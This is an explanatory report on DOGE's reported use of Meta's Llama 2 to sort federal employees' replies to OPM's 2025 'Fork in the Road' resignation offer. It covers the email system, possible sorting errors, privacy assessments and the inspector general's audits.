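# DOGE's use of Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to the "Fork in the Road" resignation offer

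## The resignation offer and the email system that collected the replies, January and February 2025

In May 2025, Wired reported that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used Meta's language model Llama 2 to process federal employees' replies to an email inviting them to resign. The Ukrainian outlet Mezha, summarising the article in *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*, reported that DOGE ran the model locally and sent no data to the internet. The two fullest official descriptions of the email system confirm that software analysed the replies, but neither mentions a language model.

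### OPM and DOGE

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's central human resources agency. It sets personnel policy and keeps records on tens of millions of people, including current and former federal employees, job applicants and family members.

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on his inauguration day, 20 January 2025, as a cost-cutting and technology initiative that became closely associated with Elon Musk. He renamed a technology unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service and moved it into the Executive Office of the President, so DOGE was not a cabinet department despite its name. He also told every agency to set up a DOGE team of at least four people. A federal court in New York described this history in a 9 June 2025 opinion, published on FindLaw, in a case about DOGE's access to OPM's records.

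Several of the newcomers held formal OPM appointments while also working for DOGE or other agencies, so "DOGE staff at OPM" can describe people who were, on paper, OPM employees. Riccardo Biasini, for example, was a senior adviser to OPM's director and the named contact for the email system. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union suing OPM, states in its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he was also on detail (on loan) to DOGE from 27 January 2025. Greg Hogan was OPM's chief information officer, responsible for its computer systems.

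### What the offer promised

OPM sent the offer on 28 January 2025 under the title "Fork in the Road". Musk had tried a similar approach with Twitter's staff after he bought the company in 2022. The email, which OPM later posted as *Original Email to Employees* (2025), began by warning that most people who had worked remotely since the Covid pandemic would have to return to the office five days a week. It said that most agencies would probably shrink and that a substantial number of employees would probably lose their protection against dismissal at will. OPM told those who wished to stay that it could not give them "full assurance" about their jobs.

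The alternative was deferred resignation. An employee who accepted would resign with effect from 30 September 2025, keep full pay and benefits until then regardless of daily workload, and be exempt from the return to the office. The employee could later choose an earlier date but not a later one. Many people understood the offer as eight months of paid leave, but those who signed the resignation letter in the email acknowledged that their agency might reassign their work, reduce their duties or put them on paid leave, and they agreed to help with the handover. OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, by contrast, told employees they were welcome to stay at home and relax or to travel to their "dream destination". Anyone who had second thoughts could ask to withdraw, but OPM added that an agency that had already consolidated or reassigned the job would likely have a valid reason to refuse.

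The offer was open to full-time federal employees, except military personnel, Postal Service employees, and people in immigration enforcement and national security jobs. OPM's published answers added public safety jobs to that list, and each agency could exclude other positions.

To accept, an employee pressed "Reply", typed the word "Resign" into the body of the message and sent it from a government account. ClearanceJobs' *Didn't Get a Fork in the Road Email* (2025) gave instructions for accepting by sending a new message to HR@opm.gov with "Resign" in the subject line. People about to retire could write "resign and retire". OPM would then send a confirmation, which might take up to 72 hours because of the volume of mail, and pass the acceptance to the employee's agency.

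These instructions bear on why anyone would want a language model to sort the replies. If an employee followed them exactly, a very simple program could recognise the reply. But an employee might also have written "I will never resign", or asked how resigning would affect a pension, and a search for the word "resign" would have caught those messages too. OPM told recipients that replies were only for accepting the offer, and that it would not review, forward or retain any others except as federal records law required. It is hard to see how OPM could have strictly kept its promise not to review other replies, since some person or program has to read a reply to discover that it is not an acceptance.

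### The deadline, the delay and the 75,000 acceptances

In a 7 February letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), senators put the number of recipients at over two million. Bloomberg Government's *Musk 'Buyout' Taken by 40,000 Federal Workers as Deadline Nears* counted nearly 2.3 million civilian federal employees but estimated that, because of exemptions, fewer than half might qualify. OPM had not released its own figure.

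Employees at first had nine days to decide. On the afternoon of 6 February, OPM's *Fork in the Road* (2025) still listed that day as the deadline. Four labour organisations had by then sued in Massachusetts, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Ezell* describes what followed. On 6 February Judge George O'Toole suspended the deadline until at least the 10th, and on the 10th he extended the suspension until further notice. OPM emailed employees that the programme remained open and would close as soon as the law allowed. On 12 February O'Toole lifted the suspension on grounds of standing and jurisdiction, without deciding whether the offer was lawful. OPM closed the programme that evening, at 7:20 pm Eastern time according to the later version of its *Fork in the Road* (2025).

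About 75,000 employees had accepted, an OPM spokesperson told MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. That is a little over 3 percent of the civilian workforce, though a larger share of those eligible. The administration had aimed for 5 to 10 percent, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people, according to E&E News' *'This feels like a coup'*. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, disputed that the result fell short. The 75,000 figure counts only acceptances, so it doesn't show how much sorting there was to do. Nobody at OPM gave a total for all the replies the mailbox received, including refusals, questions and complaints.

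The offer was expensive in the short run. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in *Federal Workforce* (2026) that deferred resignation was largely responsible for a sixfold rise in the salary cost of paid administrative leave. The total for 2025 was $9.5 billion, according to CBS News' *Trump administration paid $9.5 billion in leave for federal employees in 2025* (2026). Agencies refilled some of the vacated jobs, about 20,600 according to an analysis that OPM disputed (Newhouse, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, 2026). OPM said that even on those figures, agencies had left about 85 percent of the departures unfilled. Those figures imply some 137,000 departures, so the analysis must cover more people than the 75,000 who answered the January email.

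### How the Government-Wide Email System worked

Before January 2025 OPM could not email the whole federal workforce from one address. New leaders arrived at the agency on 20 January. On the 23rd OPM announced that it was testing "a new capability" to reach all civilian federal employees from a single address, as quoted by a Washington court in *Doe v. Office of Personnel Management* (FindLaw). OPM sent the first test email, which asked for a response, on 24 January, a second test on the 26th and the resignation offer on the 28th. According to the plaintiffs in the Washington case, some of the early messages also reached federal judges and their staff, contractors, state employees with .gov addresses and workers at the Library of Congress.

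*Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) is the best account of how the system was built. OPM's Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined the system between April and July 2025 and published the audit that September. The Government-Wide Email System (GWES) consisted of two Microsoft services and the workstation of one specialist, whom the inspector general does not name. OPM already owned most of these parts.

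Staff exported names and email addresses from the Enterprise Human Resources Integration Data Warehouse, OPM's database of personnel and payroll data from across the government. They emailed the list as a comma-separated file to the specialist, who added it to a Python script. The script ran on the workstation and sent the messages from HR@opm.gov through Azure Communication Services, a Microsoft cloud service for automated messaging. Microsoft's Office 365 provided the mailboxes. Employees' replies came back to HR@opm.gov, and other scripts on the same workstation analysed them.

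At a demonstration on 22 April, the specialist told the auditors that the system had no permanent connection to the personnel database. OPM nevertheless classed it as part of that database, so it did not need its own security approval. The inspector general objected. Hogan told the New York court that career staff had extracted the names and addresses for the manual export. The court noted in its opinion, available on FindLaw, that this was why an internal review of log-ins did not show DOGE personnel entering the databases from which the list came.

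An anonymous Reddit post dated 27 January and quoted in the Washington case alleged that someone had walked into OPM's building and plugged an email server into the network. The inspector general's list of components includes no such server.

On 28 February, OPM published its *Privacy Impact Assessment for Government-Wide Email System (GWES)* (2025), with Biasini as contact and Hogan as reviewing official. A privacy impact assessment is a public account of what personal information a government system collects, why, and how the agency protects it. According to the assessment, the GWES held employees' names, their government email addresses, the messages sent and the replies received. Some addresses came directly from the employing agencies. Filters removed addresses with wrong domains before a mailing, and the system blocked replies from outside government domains. OPM wrote that everything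 ran on government computers and in Microsoft applications.

OPM wrote that its employees "programmatically evaluate responses" to check that the system worked and to analyse what people had written. It expected to refine those analyses over time, and it might use replies to help make personnel decisions. This wording could cover either a language model or a word search. It also does not settle how OPM had handled the resignations, because OPM wrote it after the offer had closed on 12 February. By then the five-bullets emails, which asked every employee to list five things done in the previous week, had also begun, on 22 February. OPM ended its part in those requests and shut down the GWES in August 2025.

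### Language models, open weights and running locally

A language model is one possible tool for the step OPM called evaluating responses. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, reporting on plans for the five-bullets replies, described a large language model as an AI system that looks at huge amounts of text to understand, generate and process human language. Such a model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers by making the program repeatedly predict the next word in existing text and adjusting the numbers after each error. The finished model can then take a new passage and calculate which words are likely to come next.

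An operator can use such a model to sort emails by putting an instruction before each one, such as to answer "accepts", "declines" or "unclear", and having a script record the answer. The model can handle phrasing that nobody foresaw, which a word search can't, but its mistakes are harder to predict. If it misclassified 1 percent of 75,000 acceptances, 750 resignations would be recorded wrongly unless a person checked them.

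Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in July 2023, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the models' weights as files and run them without Meta's involvement. Some developers instead keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers must send their text to an outside company. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, uses the looser term "open source" for Llama models in an announcement (GSA, 2025). Strictly, open-source software also comes with the materials and permissions needed to study and change it freely.

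Running a model locally means running it on one's own computer, so the text need not go to an outside provider and the model's developer would ordinarily have no record of its use. But "locally" describes only where the model runs. The replies to HR@opm.gov had already arrived in Microsoft's email service before any script could read them. The specialist's workstation would have been a natural place to run a downloaded model, but the only software the inspector general describes on it is a Microsoft code editor and the scripts that sent the mail and analysed the replies.

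## What Llama 2 reportedly did with the replies

Public knowledge of Llama 2's role comes from Wired's article and other outlets' accounts of it. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site that drew on a write-up by the American site Ars Technica, reported that Wired had relied on internal documents. According to ITC.ua, DOGE tested Llama 2, ran it locally to keep the data off the network, and used it to sort the replies to determine who was staying and who was quitting. (The site's English text says "protested" instead of "tested", probably because of a translation error.) Mezha reported the same model, task and local set-up, but it doesn't independently confirm these details because both outlets were retelling Wired's article.

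ITC.ua dates the analysis to January. The offer went out late on 28 January, reaching one employee at around 11 pm, according to Michigan Public's *A federal worker tried to take Trump's 'Fork' resignation offer* (2025). That left three days of January for replies, but OPM took acceptances until 12 February. The January date may be imprecise. If it is accurate, DOGE may have run the model only on the earliest replies. Neither outlet reported what share of the replies the model processed.

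Neither outlet reported the model's size, DOGE's instructions for it, the categories it used, the computer it ran on or its error rate. They also did not report whether a person checked the results, or whether the output became the list of resignations that OPM passed to agencies. The closest official evidence on that last point is an August 2025 memo by Greg Hogan, OPM's chief information officer, reproduced in an audit by OPM's Office of the Inspector General. Hogan wrote that some records in the email system were "intermediary records" that had gone into later official ones, such as personnel folders and retirement files, but he did not mention how anyone had sorted them.

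The auditors found scripts on a specialist's workstation for analysing replies. Llama 2 may have run there too, but that is an inference. The auditors described no language model, which is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. They began this work in April 2025, almost two months after the offer closed, so the scripts they learned about may not have been the ones in use in February. An OPM official also repeatedly interrupted the first demonstration of the system and stopped the specialist from answering questions, and another official interrupted the second demonstration.

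### The model's size, age and memory needs

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described the models in *Llama 2* when Meta released them in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because the team had not had time to test it sufficiently for harmful behaviour. Each released size came as a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and as a chat model, which Meta trained further on example conversations and human ratings to follow instructions. An operator could sort emails with either, though the chat model is the more obvious choice.

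Llama 2 was 18 months old when OPM sent the offer, and most of its training text dated from September 2022 or earlier. Meta had already released newer models, starting with Llama 3 in April 2024. The model's age matters less for this task because the text to be sorted is part of the input. But its training data contained nothing about the Fork offer, so the operator would have had to explain the offer in the instructions.

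The paper's test scores give a rough idea of the models' ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.3 percent and the 70-billion model 68.9, compared with 86.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two Llama models were much closer on reading comprehension, averaging 61.3 and 69.4. A small model might therefore have handled short, plainly worded replies, although none of these tests involved sorting resignation emails. Touvron and colleagues advised developers to test the model on their own application before using it, but OPM has published no such test.

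All three sizes of Llama 2 can process about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. That is roughly 3,000 English words, more than enough for almost any reply.

Whether a computer can run the model depends mainly on memory. The number of bytes needed to store the parameters is the number of parameters times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. The usual format for running a model uses 16 bits per parameter. Operators often round the parameters to 4 bits, which saves three-quarters of that memory but loses some accuracy.

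| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |

The computer also needs some memory for the text it is processing, but an ordinary laptop with 16 GB could still hold either of the two smaller models at 4 bits. A workstation with a 24 GB graphics card could hold the smallest at 16 bits. The largest would need an unusually well-equipped workstation at 4 bits, and at 16 bits it would normally need several data-centre processors. The auditors call the specialist's computer a "workstation" in one place and a "laptop" in another, and do not give its specifications.

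Speed would not have been much of an obstacle either. At one reply per second, a computer would process 200,000 replies in about 56 hours.

### Why DOGE did not use Grok

Mezha and ITC.ua both explained that DOGE could not have downloaded Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, because it was a closed system at the time. Many people assumed that DOGE would use Grok because Musk led DOGE. The current versions were closed, but xAI had released the weights of the original Grok-1 in March 2024. With 314 billion parameters, that model would have needed about 157 GB of memory even at 4 bits, so Llama 2 was far easier to run on a single machine. Microsoft began offering Grok 3 through Azure only in May 2025, months after the resignation offer had closed.

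DOGE reportedly used Grok elsewhere. ITC.ua listed an internal assistant using Grok-2 among DOGE's experiments. In May 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE was using Grok to analyse government data, though Gizmodo's *Elon's DOGE Is Reportedly Using Grok AI With Government Data* noted that the extent of that use was unclear. Reuters also reported that DOGE staff had told Department of Homeland Security officials to use Grok although the department had not approved it. A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed any particular tool, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

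DOGE also rolled out a chatbot called GSAi, which ITC.ua described as running on models from Anthropic and Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that DOGE extended it to about 1,500 government workers in March 2025, after a pilot with around 150 people at the General Services Administration.

### How a language model sorts a reply

OPM and DOGE have not published their procedure. A script for this kind of sorting usually inserts each message into a fixed set of instructions, called a prompt, which might explain the offer, list the permitted labels and request only one label. The script then saves the model's answer beside the sender's address and counts the labels.

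Mail programs commonly copy the original message below a reply, and OPM's message used the word "resign" many times. Unless the script removed the copied text, a search for that word would match nearly every reply, including refusals, and a language model might confuse OPM's sample resignation letter with the employee's own words. OPM also let people accept by sending a new email with "Resign" in the subject line, so a script that passed on only the body of the message could have given the model no text.

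Prompts for Llama 2's chat models require special markers around the instructions and at the beginning and end of the text, according to *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns sorting texts by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Leaving the markers out can make the output less reliable. The models can also return something other than a label. One training example in the Llama 2 paper pairs a request for vulgar insults with a polite refusal, and an employee's angry, obscene reply might produce a similar refusal. The script would need a rule for handling output that isn't a label.

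A simple rule can sort a reply that reads only "Resign" faster than a language model can, and it gives the same result every time. But a search for "Resign" would miss "Count me in", which a language model would probably recognise as an acceptance.

Conditional replies are harder to sort. Suppose an employee wrote, "I'll resign if I can stay until December." The offer set 30 September as the latest date for leaving, but OPM made an exception for some people who were retiring by the end of the year, and a reader could not tell from the message whether this employee was one of them. A model could recognise the condition, but OPM had to decide whether to treat the message as a refusal, a question or a provisional acceptance, and the prompt would have to state that decision. Some people may also have written twice, first to accept and later to withdraw. A model that processes each message separately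 would count one acceptance and one withdrawal, so the script would have to match the messages by address and date to find the person's latest decision.

### How a nearly correct count can hide 2,000 mistakes

A count of acceptances and a list of the people who accepted need different levels of accuracy. In a hypothetical case, the mailbox receives 200,000 replies, made up of 75,000 acceptances and 125,000 other replies, and the model labels 99 percent of each group correctly.

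| | Labelled as accepting | Labelled as not accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 who accepted | 74,250 | 750 |
| 125,000 who did not accept | 1,250 | 123,750 |
| Total | 75,500 | 124,500 |

The model's count of 75,500 is less than 1 percent too high, but the model has put 2,000 people in the wrong group. The count is close because the 750 missed acceptances cancel out 750 of the 1,250 false ones. With 150,000 replies, half of them acceptances, the errors would cancel completely, and the count would be exactly right with 1,500 people still in the wrong group. Such errors would have been tolerable if the replies were sorted only to give the White House a daily total, but not if an agency used the results to end people's employment.

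The two errors would also have had different consequences. After the offer closed, OPM told agencies' human resources chiefs to email each employee who had "indicated interest", thank them for resigning and have them sign a separation agreement. An employee whom the model wrongly labelled as accepting would have received that email and could have objected before signing. Employees aged 40 or over had 45 days to consider the agreement and could revoke it within seven days of returning it. An employee whose acceptance the model missed would have received no email. The lack of a confirmation could have alerted them, but after 12 February it was too late to reply again, and they would have had to persuade someone that their original message had arrived in time.

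Combining a simple rule with a language model would remove most of the risk. Suppose, in the same hypothetical case, that 90 percent of those accepting wrote only "Resign". A rule could identify those 67,500 people without error, leaving the model 132,500 replies, 7,500 of them acceptances. At 99 percent accuracy, the model would label 8,675 replies as acceptances, 1,250 of them wrongly. A small team could read all 8,675 in a few days and correct the false ones, leaving 75 missed acceptances. The number missed would probably be higher, since the replies left for the model would be the difficult ones. It is unknown whether OPM or DOGE did anything like this.

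### Documented mistakes in handling acceptances

Some people who accepted the offer ran into serious trouble, but the causes reporters identified came after the sorting. Several agencies decided that their employees were ineligible only after some had replied. Federal News Network's *Agency exemptions to OPM's deferred resignation offer come into focus* (2025) reported that the acting director of US Citizenship and Immigration Services told staff the agency was exempt and would not accept resignations already sent. Michigan Public reported that Liz Goggin, a social worker at the Veterans Health Administration, accepted before her agency said her position was exempt. In such cases "accepts" would have been the correct label, even though the employee could not take the offer. No model could have determined eligibility from the reply alone, because it depended on the person's job and the agency's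 decisions.

The worst mix-ups involved probationary employees, who are usually recent hires and have less protection against dismissal. In the Daily Herald's *These feds took Trump's 'fork' deal. Then they got fired*, Washington Post reporters described Dave Elmstrom, who worked on energy grants at the Department of Agriculture. He replied "resign" on 5 February and was fired eight days later. A human resources worker told him that probationary employees no longer qualified. Hours after the Post asked OPM about cases like his, he received an email accepting him into the programme.

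An OPM official told the Post that probationary employees had always been eligible for the offer. The Department of Agriculture and the Federal Emergency Management Agency had told their staff the opposite and attributed that decision to OPM. Debra D'Agostino, a lawyer who represents civil servants, thought agencies had probably not checked their lists of people who had accepted against their lists of probationary employees. The Small Business Administration fired one woman by mistake, reinstated her, and fired her again a day after she accepted the offer. OPM finally sent her agreement to a work account she could no longer open.

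Nobody has published a count of these cases. Good Morning America's *Federal workers took the 'buyout.' Some got fired anyway* reported that it was unclear how many people who had accepted were mistakenly dismissed. Neither that article nor the Post's attributed the dismissals to a language model. Elmstrom had used the exact word OPM asked for, which even a simple program could have recognised.

### The later five-bullets emails

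Some commentators have linked the Llama 2 report to the wrong emails. Salvaggio (2025), in *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'*, wrote that Wired had reported that Llama 2 was used on the weekly messages in which employees listed five accomplishments. Other accounts of the article contradict this. Mezha reported that Wired could not confirm this use, though many employees believed it was happening. ITC.ua also found no evidence of it and added that some employees suspected DOGE of reusing the code.

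Separately, three people with knowledge of the system told NBC News in February that those replies would go into a large language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". They said this was why OPM had told employees not to send links or attachments. OPM did not immediately answer when reporters asked whether people would also review the replies, and the White House declined to comment, according to NBC Bay Area. The report described what officials intended to do as the first deadline arrived and did not name a model.

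That plan would also have required a language model to do a much harder task. A reply to the Fork offer usually states the employee's decision. Five lines about one week's work leave out most of what someone would need to judge whether a job is essential, such as the agency's legal duties and whether anyone else could do the work. A model prompted for a label would still produce one without that information.

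### What reporters could check at Veterans Affairs

This happened with a DOGE tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a program that used OpenAI models to find contracts the department could cancel, which he labelled "MUNCHABLE". ProPublica obtained the code and the list of more than 2,000 flagged contracts. It showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all considered the program flawed.

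ProPublica had the prompts, so it could trace errors to specific instructions. The program gave the models only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It asked them to extract the contract's value, although public databases already held the correct figure. The models valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. In one case, the model entered "not found" for every requested detail of a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, but still labelled the contract as one to cancel. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, but said that department staff had corrected the wrong values and that no contract was cancelled without human review.

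Recognising a resignation is far easier than judging a medical contract, so these failures are weak evidence of how accurate Llama 2 was at OPM. But the ceiling-lift error could occur in any sorting system that pushes a model to choose a label without enough information. The usual safeguard is an "unclear" category and a person who reads whatever falls into it. ProPublica could look for such safeguards in Lavingia's code, but OPM and DOGE have released nothing that would let anyone check whether the system that sorted the Fork replies had them.

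## Security and privacy of the replies

Mezha and ITC.ua reported that DOGE ran Llama 2 locally. If so, DOGE could have sorted employees' replies without exposing them to an AI provider's staff or to an intruder on the provider's servers. It could also have disconnected the computer from the network before running the model, though neither outlet reported that it did.

Running the model locally would not have settled who inside the government could read the replies, whether anyone had checked the computer's security, or what employees knew about the sorting. It could also have added a risk, because a script that reads thousands of emails often works from a copy of the mailbox, and a copy on a workstation is outside the mail service's access controls and logs.

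### The two privacy impact assessments

The GWES had no privacy impact assessment when OPM sent the Fork offer on 28 January 2025. OPM issued one on 5 February, after federal employees sued over the lack of one, and replaced it on 28 February.

OPM told the court that it did not have to publish either version. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires assessments for systems that collect information about the public. In the second version, OPM cited 2003 guidance from the White House budget office, which exempts systems that hold information only about federal employees. The plaintiffs' lawyer disputed in *Plaintiffs' Renewed Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (McClanahan, 2025) that the GWES held only employees' data, since some early messages had gone to other people. *OPM calls to dismiss email server lawsuit, issues missing privacy assessment* (FedScoop, 2025) reported that OPM had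 nevertheless published assessments for other systems that did hold only employees' data, including the personnel database behind the mailing list.

The table compares OPM's second version with the passages of the first version reported by FedScoop and The Record's *OPM asks judge to dismiss federal workers' lawsuit, files privacy assessment*.

| | 5 February | 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Replying | "Explicitly voluntary" | Employees could decline, with consequences that depended on the email |
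| Contents | Names, government addresses and voluntary replies | Names, government addresses, messages sent, and replies with any further details employees included |
| Location | Government computers and Microsoft mailboxes | Government computers and Microsoft applications |
| Access | A "handful" of OPM staff | A "limited number" of OPM staff who needed the information |
| Retention | Contact details kept indefinitely | Periods set by National Archives schedules |

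The phrase "explicitly voluntary" suited the Fork offer, which an employee could decline by doing nothing, but not the five-bullets emails, because Musk had announced that he would treat silence as a resignation. On 28 February the plaintiffs cited the phrase in a request for sanctions against the government. OPM replaced the assessment that same day without announcing the change, according to FedScoop's *OPM quietly swapped out privacy assessment for governmentwide email system*. Government lawyers responded that they had "never vouched for the substantive 'accuracy'" of the assessment, which is a reason not to rely heavily on it as evidence of what staff did.

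Neither version is known to have disclosed the use of Llama 2. The passages that FedScoop and The Record quoted from the first version do not describe software for analysing replies. In the second version, OPM said that employees "programmatically evaluate responses" in answer to a standard question on the form about whether a project used technology to find predictive patterns or anomalies. Answering that question did not require OPM to name any model or say whether the technology was AI.

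Employees were supposed to learn about the collection of their replies from the emails and the published assessment. The Fork email said that OPM would use a reply to process a resignation, but not how OPM would sort it.

The procedure for correcting errors had a similar gap. An employee who sent a mistaken reply could tell a manager or human resources officer, who would work with OPM to fix it. But if a program misread a correct reply, the employee would have a copy of the reply but not the label the program gave it. The employee could request records under OPM's general procedures, but would first have to suspect that such a label existed. OPM wrote that staff could look up individual replies as needed, but did not describe any routine human check.

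### Who signed the assessments and who could read the replies

Greg Hogan, OPM's chief information officer, approved both versions of the assessment. The agency's chief privacy officer or senior privacy official had signed all of its more than 30 other public assessments, according to Government Executive's *OPM skirted agency norms*. Two OPM employees told the outlet that the agency had asked at least one career employee to sign the first version and that the person had refused. An OPM spokesperson denied this and said that either a chief privacy officer or a chief information officer could sign.

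The E-Government Act gives OPM some support, because it assigns the review of an assessment to the chief information officer or an equivalent official. Marisol Cruz Cain, a director at the Government Accountability Office, told Government Executive that agencies can choose their senior privacy official, but that OPM's reason for changing the signatory was unclear. Hogan had approved the email system himself and oversaw access to its data, so his signature was not an independent check on either.

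In the second assessment, OPM wrote that nobody could open the data without specific approval from the system's owner and the official responsible for authorizing it. Users also needed a government identity card to log in. OPM did not say how many people had access. According to McClanahan, OPM's lawyer acknowledged at a hearing on 6 February that special government employees, a category of temporary appointee, had helped to develop and run the system. The OPM Office of the Inspector General later learned that staff had shared replies to the system's emails with multiple officials through OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. Those officials may all have had approval, but OPM still had to protect and eventually delete each shared copy.

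### What the inspector general examined

The inspector general's September 2025 audit is a "flash report", issued to raise urgent problems before the office finished its work. The auditors wanted to know how OPM had built the GWES and how the system had affected the agency's security. They did not report on how accurately the replies were sorted. Two months later, the OPM Office of the Inspector General wrote in *The U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Top Management Challenges* (2025) that it had not yet conducted any audits specifically about AI.

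The auditors also had trouble getting information. After complaints to their hotline and an inquiry from Congress, they began a risk assessment on 3 March 2025. OPM's managers questioned it and eventually asked for a full audit instead. The first demonstration of the system was 41 days late. The auditors then sent eight written requests. OPM missed every deadline and gave incomplete answers to six of the requests.

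OPM accepted "in principle" that it should improve its handling of audits. It attributed some of the delay to the switch from a risk assessment to an audit and to new staff who were setting up procedures for responding. The auditors acknowledged that a change of coordinators can slow an audit and that OPM's general counsel and acting director had tried to help. But they considered the consistent lateness a significant concern.

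### Four days from new leadership to a working system

OPM had the GWES working within four days of its change of leadership. According to the OPM Office of the Inspector General, building, testing and approving a new system at the agency had historically taken longer.

OPM's rules required staff to submit any change to its networks or systems for review before deploying it. Two boards would normally have examined the technical design and the effect on security, but neither examined the GWES. Hogan and the acting director approved it on their own because the project had a very short deadline. OPM's emergency procedure covered only repairs to existing services.

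OPM replied that the boards could only make recommendations and that the chief information officer always made the final decision. It wrote that Hogan had considered the effect on the network and had consulted the acting director, who had earlier helped build the personnel database. OPM also argued that the administration urgently needed to reach employees, and that emailing an entire workforce would be routine at almost any other large organisation.

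This answer reasonably explains who had the authority to approve the system, but it is weaker as a response to the auditors' main complaint that nobody had recorded or tested the changes. A board whose advice is not binding can still notice a missing safeguard, and later reviewers can learn from its paperwork what staff installed. If OPM's staff had planned to run a language model on the replies, this kind of review would have been a natural place to record it.

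### Whether the system had an authorization to operate

An authorization to operate is the formal decision that a federal information system is secure enough to use. OPM classed the GWES as part of the personnel database, which extended the database's authorization and protections to the GWES. OPM explained that emailing the people listed in a database was a natural extension of the database.

The auditors disagreed. OPM's own diagrams supported the specialist's account that the two systems were separate. Staff did not complete the form for registering a new system until more than three months after the launch. OPM's technical staff had analysed the security of the GWES soon after it went live. They assumed it belonged to the database but still recommended choosing and testing protections for it as soon as possible. By 4 August 2025, the chief information officer's staff had not done this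 properly.

OPM answered that the two systems served the same purpose, that federal policy lets agencies set the boundaries between systems, and that agencies commonly put several related applications under one authorization. The last point fairly describes general practice, but a shared authorization protects data only if the shared safeguards apply to the added part, and the auditors concluded that the GWES could not inherit the database's safeguards.

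OPM had given a different explanation in its February privacy assessment, writing that the Microsoft applications had an authorization and that the government computers holding the data were subject to "standard security requirements". McClanahan cited a 2021 OPM assessment to argue that even the Office 365 authorization seemed to have expired in 2023. OPM could have renewed it without updating that document, so this is not strong evidence of a lapse. In any case, authorizing a mail service does not amount to checking a script or a downloaded model on somebody's workstation.

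The auditors compared the resulting weaknesses with those at OPM a decade earlier. Hackers had stolen about 22 million background-investigation records from the agency in a breach that came to light in 2015. The auditors did not report that anyone had broken into the GWES.

### Where OPM kept the replies

In discussing the five-bullets emails, the OPM Office of the Inspector General said that OPM may have held replies in Office 365 mailboxes, in archived email storage and on the specialist's laptop, in addition to the copies shared through OneDrive. Employees had sent their Fork replies to the same address, so those may have ended up in the same places, but the auditors did not trace them separately.

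The auditors' concern about classified information also relates to the five-bullets emails. Employees with secret work had to describe what they had done each week, and many believed they could lose their jobs if they did not answer. An adversary who collected enough answers might have learned something sensitive, even if each answer was harmless on its own. OPM had no procedure for finding such material, and the auditors did not know what security clearances the people with access held. The auditors did not report finding any classified information.

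OPM replied that it had clearly told employees not to send classified information, links, attachments or sensitive personal details. The auditors pointed out that the first five-bullets email, sent on 22 February, had not mentioned sensitive or personal information and had given employees one business day to answer. OPM added a warning about sensitive material to later emails but did not define the term.

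A typical Fork reply carried much less risk of this kind, since it might contain only the word "Resign". But it was still personal information, because the sender's name and address, with that word, showed that a particular official planned to leave a particular agency. Some people may also have added details about their health or family.

### The shutdown and the disposal of the records

The auditors sent OPM a draft of their report on 4 August 2025 and met its director, Scott Kupor, the same day. On 5 August, Kupor announced the end of the five-bullets programme. On 8 August, Hogan sent him a memo announcing the immediate shutdown of the GWES.

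OPM and its Office of the Inspector General described the order of events differently. OPM wrote that Kupor had decided the five-bullets programme was no longer needed before the agency received the draft. The Office of the Inspector General wrote in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), covering April to September 2025, that OPM had decided to shut down the system after auditors raised concerns. Both accounts could be true, since ending the weekly emails and closing the system were separate decisions.

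Hogan also wrote that he would authorize staff to dispose of all copies of the records in the GWES, following National Archives guidance. He reasoned that OPM or other agencies already held any records they needed elsewhere. He wrote that some messages were "transitory" records, which agencies generally keep for less than 180 days. The first Fork replies had reached that age on 27 July, and the last would reach it on 11 August. The memo shows that Hogan intended to approve the disposal, but it does not show whether anyone carried it out.

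If staff did delete the replies, measuring how well Llama 2 had sorted them would be very difficult. An auditor would need the original messages and the model's labels, and preferably the prompt. Personnel files would show who eventually signed a separation agreement, but a person whose acceptance the model had missed might not have one on file. That person could still have the email in a "Sent" folder, or their agency might have a copy. Either copy could prove an individual mistake, but gathering enough messages from dozens of agencies to estimate an error rate would be a huge task.

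Hogan's memo did not mention the scripts on the specialist's workstation, or any prompts or model files. OPM's wider records might not cover them either. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) reported that the agency had not finished its procedures for keeping a software inventory, although OPM said that it tracked all its software by hand. Of the 55 systems the auditors examined, 19 did not meet the basic federal standard for logging activity. These results are agency-wide, not specific to the GWES. Even a good inventory could miss Llama 2, because an operator can copy a model's files to a computer without formally installing them.

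### The unfinished audit

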